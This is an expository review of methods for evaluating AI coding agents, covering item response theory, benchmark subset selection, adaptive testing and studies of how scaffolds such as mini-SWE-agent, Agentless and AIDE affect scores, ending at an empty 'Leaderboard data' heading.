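A task that every agent passes says nothing about which agent is better, and neither does a task that every agent fails. *Item response theory*, a set of statistical methods developed for human exams, makes this precise. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply it to coding agents. In its simplest form, each agent has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty b, and the probability of a pass is

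p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes the task half the time. It passes 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 95% of the time if its ability is three units above.

*Fisher information* measures how much one result helps to pin down θ. It is the square of the rate at which p rises with ability, divided by the variance of the result. In this model both the rate and the variance equal p(1 − p), so the information is also p(1 − p):

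- p = 0.5 gives 0.25, the maximum.
- p = 0.7 gives 0.21, or 84% of the maximum.
- p = 0.95 gives 0.0475, or 19% of the maximum.

About five tasks that an agent passes 95% of the time therefore provide as much information as one that it passes half the time. The curve is fairly flat in the middle, so the selected tasks don't need pass rates of exactly 50%.

The p in this formula is specific to one agent, so it can differ from the share of past agents that passed the task. If half of all past agents passed a task, the strong agents may nearly always pass it and the weak ones nearly always fail it. Such a task separates strong agents from weak ones but is of little use for comparing two strong agents.

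### The 30–70% filter

Ndzomga turned this idea into a rule of keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of past agents passed. Ndzomga tested the rule on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 101 agents and 23 scaffolds, and on seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, each with 13 to 38 agents and two scaffolds. These seven include SWE-bench Verified Mini and benchmarks for web browsing, customer service and scientific programming.

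A subset would look better than it is if it were tested on the same agents whose results were used to choose it. Ndzomga therefore used nested validation, setting some agents aside, calculating pass rates and selecting tasks using only the others, and then testing the subset on the agents set aside. The study did this in five ways, leaving out one agent at a time, one agent within a single scaffold, a random fifth of the agents, all agents with a given scaffold, or agents submitted later than those used for selection.

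The methods compared with the filter selected the same number of tasks as it did. Random selection used 100 draws. Greedy selection added one task at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the prediction of full scores. The table shows Spearman's ρ averaged over the validation methods.

| Benchmark | Tasks kept by the filter | Filter | Greedy | Random, average | Random, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
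| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
| GAIA | 82 of 165 | 0.946 | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.872 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 28 of 50 | 0.944 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.708 |
| USACO | 93 of 307 | 0.938 | 0.886 | 0.924 | 0.700 |
| Online Mind2Web | 95 of 300 | 0.921 | 0.612 | 0.808 | 0.543 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 21 of 50 | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.903 | 0.695 |
| CoreBench Hard | 15 of 45 | 0.901 | 0.869 | 0.780 | 0.588 |
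| SciCode | 4 of 65 | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.364 | −0.189 |

On the first seven benchmarks, the filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. It failed on SciCode, where most tasks are so hard for agents that only four fall in the band. Ndzomga excluded SciCode from the filter's main results and advises against using the filter when fewer than a tenth of the tasks qualify even after the band is widened.

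The filter has a real advantage over random selection on some benchmarks and a negligible one on others. On Terminal-Bench, the average random draw did exactly as well as the filter. Different Terminal-Bench tasks tend to favor the same agents, so almost any large sample of them gives the same ranking. Mind2Web tasks show little such agreement, and the filter helped a great deal there. Ndzomga argues that averages make random selection look better than it is, because an evaluator draws only once and may be unlucky. That is fair, but the worst of several hundred draws is an extreme case. On Mini, random draws typically fell within about 0.03 of their average, and the filter's lead was smaller than that.

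Dropping the hardest tasks seems to matter most. Across the benchmarks, a subset of the easiest tasks had an average ρ of 0.894, close to the filter's 0.910, while a subset of the hardest had 0.638. The easiest tasks on a difficult benchmark are often of medium difficulty.

The subset's ranking agrees with the full ranking partly because they share data. The 39 Terminal-Bench tasks make up 44% of the full score, and the subset's results come from the same trials. A fresh run on the subset would have different random variation, so it would probably agree somewhat less.

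### What happens with new scaffolds

When Ndzomga left out one agent at a time and picked the best selection method for each benchmark, the averages were 0.95 for ρ and 0.90 for R². Leaving out whole scaffolds lowered ρ only slightly, to 0.92, but lowered R² to 0.65. On Mind2Web, R² became negative while ρ stayed above 0.90.

A new scaffold can change the relation between subset scores and full scores. If it adds about the same amount to every agent's full score, a regression fitted to older scaffolds will mispredict all of their full scores, as with Subset 1 in the example. The subset still ranks the agents correctly as long as a higher subset score goes with a higher full score and the remaining errors are smaller than the gaps between agents.

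Scaffolds may not be the whole explanation, though. R² fell even further, to 0.54, when Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents. On the smaller benchmarks, a fifth is only three to eight agents, too few for a stable R². The evidence that order is easier to preserve than scores is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular cause.

### How much careful selection adds

Research on shortening AI benchmarks began with tests that need only one answer per question. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues showed in *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) that 100 selected questions could accurately estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,000 questions.

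Later work suggests that how the questions are chosen matters less than how the results are analysed. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using 50 questions per model. Drawing questions at random and fitting a regression to the results reduced the error by 37% compared with simply averaging the results of a random sample. Repeating this 10,000 times and keeping the best subset increased the reduction only to 42%.

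*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result for agents. Its 40-task subset ranks 25 entries in nearly the same order as the full benchmark (τ = 0.94), but so does almost any 40-task subset with equal numbers of tasks from each category. Careful selection mainly made the estimated scores more accurate.

The share of tasks needed to keep the ranking varies by benchmark. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, looked for the smallest subset that reliably preserved the ranking on each of four benchmarks. That subset was 50 of 295 tasks on OSWorld but 52 of 63 on OSWorld2.

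### Choosing the next task as the test goes on

In *adaptive testing*, an evaluator chooses each task based on the agent's earlier results instead of giving every agent the same subset. After a pass, the estimate of the agent's ability goes up and the next task is harder, and after a failure the next task is easier. The agent keeps getting tasks it has about an even chance of passing, which are the most informative about its ability.

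Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, simulated adaptive tests with 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, using task difficulties estimated from other runs. The predicted score differed from the real one by an average of 3.2 points with 25 adaptively chosen tasks, 4.8 points with 25 random tasks and the same statistical model, and 7.0 points with the plain pass rate on those random tasks. More than half of the improvement over the plain pass rate came from accounting for task difficulty, and the rest from choosing tasks adaptively.

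Ge and colleagues also started the test with an estimate of the new agent's ability, based on earlier results for its model and its scaffold. This estimate was as accurate as one based on the agent's results on about ten random tasks. By about 40 tasks, the starting estimate no longer mattered, and random selection did about as well as the adaptive methods.

Adaptive testing of agents has practical drawbacks. The evaluator has to wait for one result before choosing the next task, which is slow when a trial takes hours. Two agents may also attempt mostly different tasks, so a reader can't compare them task by task.

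### Checking one agent during development

A developer who has changed a prompt or swapped the model usually wants to know whether the agent's pass rate rose or fell. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case. The subset has to match the full benchmark's mix of easy and hard tasks, so it includes tasks that the 30–70% filter would drop.

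The method uses the trajectories of earlier full runs:

1. Group the tasks by how many of the earlier runs passed them, and give each group its fair share of the subset.
2. Delete words from the trajectories that reveal the outcome, such as "passed", or identify the repository.
3. Convert each trajectory into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
4. In each group, choose the tasks whose embeddings are closest to the group's average. These are the tasks on which the agent behaved most typically.

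To test the method, Ayyad and colleagues sampled 1,000 artificial benchmarks of 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They selected tasks using earlier runs and measured the error on later ones. The table gives errors in percentage points for subsets of 10%, or 25 tasks. An unlucky draw has a larger maximum error than 95% of random draws.

| Selection method | Typical error, new model or settings | Typical error, new scaffold | Maximum error in an unlucky draw, new model or settings | Maximum error in an unlucky draw, new scaffold |
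|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.4 | 23.2 |
| Random within groups | 5.0 | 4.2 | 15.9 | 14.9 |
| Trajectories within groups | 4.3 | 4.0 | 8.6 (no random draw) | 9.0 (no random draw) |

Grouping tasks by past results accounts for most of the reduction in typical error, and it needs only a record of passes and failures. Adding trajectories mainly protects against unlucky draws. In one draw with grouping alone, the agent passed all 12 selected tasks, so its estimated pass rate was 100% when the true rate was 43%. The trajectory method estimated 42% for the same case. Its advantage shrinks as subsets grow, and with 30% of the tasks it was no better than random selection within groups when the scaffold changed.

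A 10% subset used about 10% of the tokens, so token use fell roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. But in a subset of 25 tasks, each task is worth 4 percentage points, so the subset can reveal a serious drop in performance but not a drop of one or two points.

### Where a subset can mislead

All of these methods except plain random sampling need results from earlier full runs. Ndzomga considers five to ten agents enough for a first selection and about 15 for a stable one. Pass rates from so few agents are rough. If ten agents each have an 80% chance of passing a task, there is about a one-in-three chance that seven or fewer will pass, which would put the task inside the band. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing for which the standard methods were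 designed. A school exam may have thousands of test takers and a few dozen questions, while an agent benchmark often has more tasks than agents.

Outsiders may not have the data at all. Ge and colleagues name MLE-bench, PaperBench and RE-Bench among the benchmarks without public task-by-task results.

The useful band also shifts as agents improve. If a new generation is two units more able, it passes 88% of the time on a task that the previous generation passed half the time, and each trial gives less than half as much information. On the repaired SWE-bench Pro, even the weakest of 11 agents resolved 87% of the tasks, so a 30–70% filter would keep very few of them.

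Evaluators most want to test newly released models, but the scores of these models are also the hardest to predict. When Zhang and colleagues used results from weaker models to predict the scores of stronger ones, most methods did no better than taking the average score on a random sample of questions. A new kind of scaffold poses a similar risk. Suppose all past agents failed a group of tasks because they could not manage long-running programs. The filter would drop those tasks, and a scaffold that solved the problem would get no credit.

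As with Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, a high rank correlation between a subset and the full benchmark is little evidence that the two rank agents of similar ability in the same order. If a subset reverses the order of the top five of 20 agents and leaves the other 15 in place, Spearman's ρ is still 0.97, even though the fifth-best agent now ranks first. Leading agents often have similar scores, and even the full benchmark may not have enough informative tasks to separate them.

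### A working procedure

For an evaluator who wants to rank agents on a benchmark with public task-by-task results, the evidence supports the following steps.

1. Collect full runs from at least 15 agents, with several scaffolds and some agents about as strong as those to be tested. Remove faulty tasks, and check that each agent's task results add up to its reported score. Bulut found a run with a reported score of 69.6% whose file marked every task as failed.
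2. Keep the tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%. If these are fewer than a tenth of the benchmark, widen the band to 25–75% and then to 15–85%. If the aim is to compare leading agents, calculate the pass rates from strong agents only.
3. Test the subset on agents and scaffolds that played no part in choosing it. Compare it with random subsets of the same size, scored in the same way, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) does. Check the order of the top agents separately. If the subset does no better than random ones, a random sample fixed in advance is simpler.
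4. Publish the list of tasks and run every new agent on all of them. Report the ranking, and don't present the subset's pass rate as a score on the full benchmark. If readers need a full score, give a regression estimate with its margin of error.
5. Repeat the full benchmark from time to time, and whenever an agent does far better than its predecessors or uses a new kind of scaffold. Ndzomga suggests choosing new tasks once ρ falls below 0.75. That is late, because the average random subset did better than 0.75 on seven of the eight benchmarks. A safer trigger is the point at which the chosen subset no longer beats random ones.

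## What a scaffold does

Every agent in these rankings is a model running in a scaffold, and the same model can solve a task in one scaffold and fail it in another. In *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026), two scaffolds running the model Qwen solved almost the same number of tasks, but each solved dozens that the other missed.

### The parts

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds. It describes how they work but does not measure which designs perform best, so the evidence on what each part contributes comes mostly from other research.

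The instructions describe the task and how the model should approach it. An instruction to reproduce a bug before editing may prevent a wrong diagnosis, while an instruction to make the smallest possible change may lead the model to patch only the symptom. The wording can also matter very little. Rombaut cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing tests changed results by at most 2.6 percentage points.

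Scaffolds provide anywhere from no tools, as in Aider, where the user picks the files, to 37 in Moatless Tools. But every scaffold that lets the model choose its own actions gives it some way to read, search, edit and run code. The format for edits matters because a model can produce the right change and still specify it incorrectly. GPT-5.2, for example, reproduced a Django repair from memory but put the wrong line numbers in the patch. Several scaffolds avoid line numbers by having the model quote the old text and supply the new. Tools can also cause failures. MLAB, a general-purpose research scaffold, let GPT-4o open files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's *context window*, the most text it can take in at once.

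Even with short files, the history of commands and results grows at every step until it no longer fits in the model's context window. The minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent keeps the whole history and crashes at the limit. SWE-agent keeps the first and most recent results and drops those in between, while OpenHands and Codex have a model summarise the older history. Shortening the history can leave enough room to finish a task, but it can also remove an error message the agent needs to understand the bug. Google's Gemini CLI therefore prompts the model after each summary to check whether anything important is missing.

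The control loop sets the order of the work. In seven of the 13 scaffolds, the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one. Such a model can drop a wrong diagnosis when a test fails, but it can also repeat a useless search many times. Other scaffolds impose fixed stages, or explore several possible repairs and return to an earlier state when one looks unpromising.

Some scaffolds check the model's work. Aider runs the project's tests after an edit and sends any errors back to the model, up to a set number of times. SWE-agent can make several complete attempts and have a reviewer model choose one, which the benchmark grades as a single trial. These checks can produce a correct patch after the model's first attempt fails, but a faulty check can discard a patch that was correct.

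Five of the scaffolds let the model start *sub-agents*, which are separate runs with their own instructions and history. In Codex, the model can give a sub-agent a job, send it messages and wait for the result. A sub-agent can search a large codebase without filling the main model's history with files. But the main model depends on the sub-agent's report, and may miss a bug if the report leaves out the relevant file.

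Finally, a scaffold needs a rule for stopping. If the model can stop at any point, it may submit the first change that seems to work. A limit on steps or time keeps the agent from running indefinitely but can cut it off when it is close to a solution. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that reaching the step limit was a typical failure of the OpenHands scaffold with both models tested.

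### Three designs for coding

The developers of SWE-agent built mini-SWE-agent as an example of the simplest complete scaffold. OpenHands and Codex use the same basic loop, with more tools and more ways to manage a long task. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) designed Agentless as an alternative to such loops. It takes the model through a fixed series of stages.

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands and Codex | Agentless |
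|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step | The model | The model | The scaffold |
| Tools for the model | A command line | Separate tools for editing files, running commands and other jobs | None in the original version |
| History | Complete, until it no longer fits | Summarised when it gets long | None carried over between calls |
| Checks on the patch | Whatever the model runs | Whatever the model runs | Existing tests, a generated test and a vote |
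| Sub-agents | No | Yes | No |
| End of the run | The model submits, or a limit is reached | The model finishes, or a limit is reached | The last stage is complete |

Claude Code belongs with OpenHands and Codex, but Rombaut left it out because Anthropic had not published its source code. These scaffolds have larger toolsets. Each specialised tool makes one job easier but also gives the model another option at every step. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that none of Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode led consistently across models.

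Even a minimal scaffold changes over time. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 has the model issue them as tool calls. According to the SWE-bench website, results from the two versions aren't necessarily comparable.

### The date bug in two scaffolds

The simplest loop and the fixed pipeline handle the invented date library that rejects 29 February 2024 very differently. In mini-SWE-agent, the model starts with the complaint and a command line. Its first command might search the library for "February", and the scaffold sends back the matching lines. The model then prints the function that counts the days in a month, writes a short script that parses 29 February 2024, and reproduces the error from the complaint. It changes 28 to 29 and reruns the script, which now works.

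As before, this crude fix would fail the hidden tests. The scaffold runs no checks of its own, so the outcome depends on whether the model also tries 29 February 2023 before submitting.

Agentless handles the same complaint in a fixed order:

1. The scaffold shows the model the complaint and a list of the library's files, and asks which look suspicious. It combines the answer with a search for code that resembles the complaint, and keeps three files.
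2. The model sees an outline of these files, with the names of functions but not their contents, and picks the functions that seem relevant.
3. The model reads those functions and marks the places to edit. The scaffold repeats this step four times, because the answers may differ.
4. For each of the four answers, the model writes ten patches, making 40 in all.
5. The model writes 40 test scripts meant to reproduce the complaint. The scaffold discards any that don't show the error on the old code, then keeps the most common of the rest.
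6. The scaffold runs the project's existing tests and keeps the patches that break the fewest. From these it keeps the ones that pass the new test, and submits whichever patch occurs most often.

The new test comes from the complaint, so it may cover only the 2024 date. In that case, patches that just change 28 to 29 will also pass, and Agentless will choose among the passing patches by vote. It counts patches as identical if they differ only in spacing or comments. Suppose 12 patches make the crude change and 28 have a correct leap-year rule, written in four ways that occur seven times each. The crude patch wins with 12 votes against 7 for each correct version, even though most of the patches are correct.

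Xia and colleagues measured what each check added on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using GPT-4o. Voting alone resolved 77 tasks, adding the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the generated tests raised it to 96. At least one of the 40 patches was correct on 126 tasks, so better selection alone could have resolved 30 more. The generated tests were often faulty. Agentless produced one for 213 tasks, but only 94 of them passed on the developers' own repair. Agentless ignores a generated test that no patch passes, which limits the harm from faulty tests.

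The early stages lose information as well. In 81.7% of tasks, the files selected in the first step included the places that the real repair changed. This fell to 58.3% after the second step, and to about half for each of the four final selections. Some bugs can be fixed elsewhere, so these losses don't all cause failures. But if the code for leap years is in a fourth file, it will never reach the later stages. *PatchPilot* (2025) criticises the design because the pipeline can't go back and revise the diagnosis when the patches fail validation. Agentless did about as well as commercial agents when the issue contained a clue to the location of the bug, and worse when it didn't.

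The fixed pipeline was cheap, at $0.70 per task, and it doesn't require a model that can plan a long series of actions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tested its models with a simplified version so that the test would focus on writing the repair. Zhao and colleagues also simplified the pipeline. They had Agentless write a single patch per task and left out its tests, so their results are weak evidence of how the full design performs.

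### AIDE's search for a better program

In machine learning, a scaffold can give every attempt a score by testing the trained model on *validation data*, a part of the training data set aside for this purpose. AIDE, the scaffold behind the best results in the first MLE-bench experiments, uses these scores to organise the work. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe the aim as finding the program s with the highest validation score h(s):

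s* = argmax h(s)

To produce a new program, the model can *draft* one from scratch, *debug* one that crashed, or *improve* a working one with a single change, so that the effect of the change is clear. AIDE chooses among these by a fixed rule. It first drafts a set number of programs, then debugs broken ones, up to a limit on repeated repairs, and otherwise improves the program with the best score.

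In the invented competition on diseased leaves, a short run might go like this:

| Program | How AIDE produced it | Validation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft: a small image model | 0.900 |
| 2 | Draft: a larger model already trained on other photographs | Crashed |
| 3 | Draft: decision trees using the colours in each photograph | 0.870 |
| 4 | Debug program 2 | 0.925 |
| 5 | Improve program 4: add rotated copies of the photographs | 0.938 |
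| 6 | Improve program 5: use larger images | 0.934 |
| 7 | Improve program 5: average several trained models | 0.943 |

Program 6 did worse than program 5, so AIDE returned to program 5 for the next change. If time ran out here, it would submit the predictions from program 7. A general-purpose loop could do the same work, but the model would have to track the versions and decide for itself to continue. AIDE also gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, so a long run doesn't fill the context window.

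In an early comparison on MLE-bench's leaderboard, GPT-4o had a medal rate of 8.6% with the AIDE scaffold, 4.9% with OpenHands and 1.6% with MLAB. (The original paper reports 8.7%, 4.4% and 0.8%.) AIDE led mainly because its valid submissions won medals more often. In the paper, about 16% of valid submissions won a medal with AIDE, compared with 8% with OpenHands and 2% with MLAB. The share of attempts that produced a valid submission varied less, at 54.9% with AIDE, 52.0% with OpenHands and 44.3% with MLAB.

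Chan and colleagues found a likely reason in the trajectories. OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, although the instructions were to keep improving the score for the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until time ran out or it had produced 500 programs. None of the three handled the machine's limits well, and runs often ended early because a command used up the memory or disk. These results date from 2024, and a newer model may need less prompting to keep working.

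Jiang and colleagues, who built AIDE, also report that it raised o1-preview's medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 7.6% to 36.4%. Part of this gain came from an increase in valid submissions, from 63.6% to 92.4%. AIDE did less well on problems where an improvement took several steps. In one RE-Bench task, it kept making small repairs to the same approach when it needed a new strategy. This can happen when an agent always improves its current best program, because a different approach may score worse at first.

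### Search policies and operators

A more sophisticated search might avoid such dead ends. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Meta, tested this by separating two parts of the scaffold. The *search policy* chooses which program to work on next. The *operators* are the ways of changing a program, such as AIDE's draft, debug and improve.

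The team compared AIDE's greedy policy with two others. Monte Carlo tree search divides its effort between programs that have led to good results and ones it has rarely tried. Evolutionary search keeps a group of programs and produces new ones from the better members. According to *ScienceFlow*'s summary of the results, the more advanced policies brought little benefit with AIDE's operators, which were a main bottleneck. Returning to a neglected program won't help much if the model then suggests the same kind of change as before.

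The operators are largely prompts, so changing them changes what the model has to do at each step. *DrugSAGE* (2026) describes a version of AIRA-dojo, the software from Toledo's team, for predicting the properties of molecules. Its draft prompt asks the model for a complete program that implements one promising approach. The scaffold varies whether the draft should be simple, normal or complex, which gives the search a wider range of starting points.

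The best combination of policy and operators raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%, a record at the time. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* attributes high performance to the interaction between policy and operators, so the gain can't be divided neatly between them. A stronger model also helps, because the model carries out the operators. *MARS* (2026) reports that AIRA-dojo won medals in 20.0% of attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview on what appear to be MLE-bench's 15 hardest competitions.

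Toledo and colleagues also found a gap between validation and test scores that can mislead the search. Validation scores depend partly on luck, so a scaffold that keeps the highest-scoring of many programs tends to keep one with a lucky score. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs for the leaf competition, all with a true score of 0.940, and the validation scores typically miss by 0.005 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the highest validation score will be about 0.953. That is above the silver medal cutoff of 0.948, but the program will probably earn a bronze. In practice the gap would be smaller, because the programs share the same validation data, which makes many of their errors coincide.

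The same luck affects the search while it runs. AIDE may spend hours improving a program that only seemed to be the best, while a better one gets no further work. More search can't fix this by itself, since the highest of 500 scores is likely to owe even more to luck than the highest of 100. Mistakes in the validation data can have a similar effect. If photographs of the same leaf appear in both the training and validation data, the search will favour programs that recognise individual leaves. The MLE-STAR scaffold checks for this kind of leak.

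### One scaffold with two settings

For coding, Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a few parts of a scaffold while keeping the rest the same. The scaffold, Yuj, ran the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 480 seconds for each attempt. In the control setting, the model saw the full history at every step, and the run ended when the history no longer fitted in the context window. The other setting made three changes:

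- Once the history filled half the window, Yuj shortened older tool results, keeping the beginning and end of each. The four newest results stayed complete, and the limit on length became stricter as a result got older.
- If the model repeated a failing command or kept rereading files without making an edit, Yuj told it to try something else.
- Yuj corrected or blocked a few predictable command mistakes, and kept very long setup output out of the history.

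In one Django task, the first change reduced a result of 26,684 characters to 512. Lewis ran the comparison with three window sizes:

| Context window | Tasks resolved, control | Tasks resolved, with the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 of 169 | 72 of 169 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 of 169 | 87 of 169 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 of 169 | 101 of 169 |

With the smallest window, 34 tasks were resolved only with the changes and five only without them, a difference far too large to be chance. The gain with the middle window is less certain (p = 0.06). The history almost always fit in the widest window, and there the changes made no real difference and did no visible harm, although shortening old results could have hidden something important.

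The changes helped mainly by letting the model keep working. When the context window was small, many control runs filled it before the model had edited any code. The changes let the model read more than twice as much before half of the runs ended that way. The model also made about twice as many calls in total, 6,517 compared with 3,280, so the higher score took more computing.

Three other small models also resolved more tasks with the changes under the same tight limit: Devstral went from 22 to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25. On 316 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the changes raised the number Qwen3.6 resolved from 31 to 72 in a tight context window. In a wide one, it resolved 101 without the changes and 99 with them.

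Lewis always applied the three changes together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Lewis also ran each task only once per setting. The evidence is strongest for small models with small context windows. A frontier model with a much larger window might benefit similarly on tasks long enough to fill it, but Lewis didn't test this.

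## How much the scaffold changes the score

Depending on the study, moving a model to a different scaffold changes its score by more than 40 percentage points or by too little to measure. Most comparisons swap the whole scaffold and keep the model and tasks the same, so they show how much the choice of scaffold matters in a particular setting, but usually not which part is responsible. Lewis instead altered a few parts of one scaffold.

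### Experiments with large gaps

Zhao and colleagues ran three small open models in six scaffolds on their 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. The pairings resolved these numbers of tasks:

| Scaffold | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| OpenCode | 61 | 51 | 44 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 | 49 | 22 |
| SWE-agent | 22 | 51 | 31 |
| Agentless | 39 | 23 | 17 |
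| AutoCodeRover | 19 | 28 | 27 |
| Gap between best and worst | 44 | 28 | 37 |

Each agent had one attempt per task, so the study can't measure how much results vary from run to run. Chance could produce a gap of a few tasks, but not a gap of 40.

Agentless ran in its simplified form, and AutoCodeRover, which has the model search for relevant functions before it writes a patch, ran without its usual check against existing tests. The other four scaffolds let the model choose its own actions. The gap between the best and worst of these four is 41 tasks for Qwen3-Coder-Next, 32 for Devstral and 9 for GLM. Most of Qwen3-Coder-Next's gap is due to SWE-agent, since the other three scaffolds are within six tasks of one another.

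Zheng and colleagues ran a larger comparison on Claw-SWE-Bench, with seven general-purpose scaffolds, three models and three runs of all 350 tasks. The best and worst scaffolds were 10.2 points apart with GLM 5.1, 24.3 with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. (An earlier version of the paper, with five scaffolds, gave a gap of 27.4 points for one model.)

Hermes Agent came first with all three models, and GenericAgent, a scaffold designed to use few tokens, came last. Another scaffold was a variant of GenericAgent that an automatic method had tuned on the test tasks. Without these two, the gaps shrink to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points.

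*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on each of four scaffolds (OpenCode, Codex, Pi and DeepAgents) and ran every task four times. The table gives each model's lowest and highest pass rates across the scaffolds.

| Model | 45 SWE-bench tasks | Gap (points) | Terminal-Bench 2 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1% to 36.1% | 5 | 37.6% to 45.8% | 8 |
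| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0% to 26.7% | 12 | 26.1% to 28.7% | 3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% to 62.8% | 32 | 21.6% to 39.6% | 18 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 10.6% to 48.9% | 38 | 30.6% to 43.8% | 13 |

On the same SWE-bench tasks, the gap between scores with the same four scaffolds is 5 points for DeepSeek and 38 for Kimi. A study that tested only one of these models would have concluded either that scaffolds hardly matter or that they matter a lot, depending on the model it chose.

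### Experiments with small gaps

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a separate collection of command-line tasks from Alibaba. Each agent had one attempt per task. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose passed 48% of the tasks, and OpenCode and OpenHands each passed 50%. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose passed 38% and the other two each passed 46%.

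The 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points. For Qwen's 2-point gap between Goose and OpenCode, it runs from 12 points in OpenCode's favour to 8 in Goose's. The true differences could therefore be larger than 10 points. Vats and Golev also gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt and working advice, which may have made them more alike than the versions people normally use.

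*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the common belief that a model does best in its own maker's scaffold. Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, and both models in deepagents, a neutral scaffold that works with any company's models. The 80 tasks came from private repositories and recent programming contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each agent attempted every task twice.

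| Model | Maker's scaffold | Neutral scaffold | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Neither result shows an advantage for the maker's scaffold, but both intervals include a possible advantage of several points. The tasks were also not a random sample. Arjmandi first ran both makers' agents on 256 tasks, and the final 80 include all 24 on which only one agent had succeeded.

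METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) scores agents by time horizon, the length of task they can complete about half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR normally uses two scaffolds of its own: ReAct, a simple loop, and Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and has the model rate them.

METR resampled its results many times to see how often each commercial scaffold beat one of METR's own. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. Preliminary results suggested that ReAct was the better of METR's two scaffolds for Opus 4.5 and Triframe the better for GPT-5, so METR probably compared each commercial scaffold with the stronger of its own two. Giving Claude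 Code four times as many tokens barely changed the preliminary result.

Unlike the studies above, Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of running the same agent again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the longest time estimates, and repeated some of the runs without changing anything. A typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

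Four of the models also ran on a larger set of up to 445 tasks. In eight of the 12 comparisons between two scaffolds running the same model, the 90% interval ruled out a true gap of more than 5 points. Claude Code, a full commercial product, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model just a command line, differed by only 0.2 points on average.

| Study | Scaffolds × models | Tasks | Attempts per task | Gap between best and worst scaffold |
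|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 6 × 3 | 100 | 1 | 28 to 44 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench | 4 × 4 | 45 | 4 | 5 to 38 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 × 3 | 350 | 3 | 10 to 24 points |
| Liu and Han, larger set | 3 × 4 | 391 to 445 | 1 or 2 | 2 to 9 points |
| Vats and Golev | 3 × 2 | 50 | 1 | 2 to 8 points |
| Arjmandi | 2 for each of 2 models | 80 | 2 | 1 point |

The gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of scaffolds tested. If scaffold effects followed a bell curve, the expected gap among six scaffolds would be more than twice the expected gap between two. This explains some of the pattern in the table, but not why one gap is 44 points and another is 1.

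### Leaderboard data

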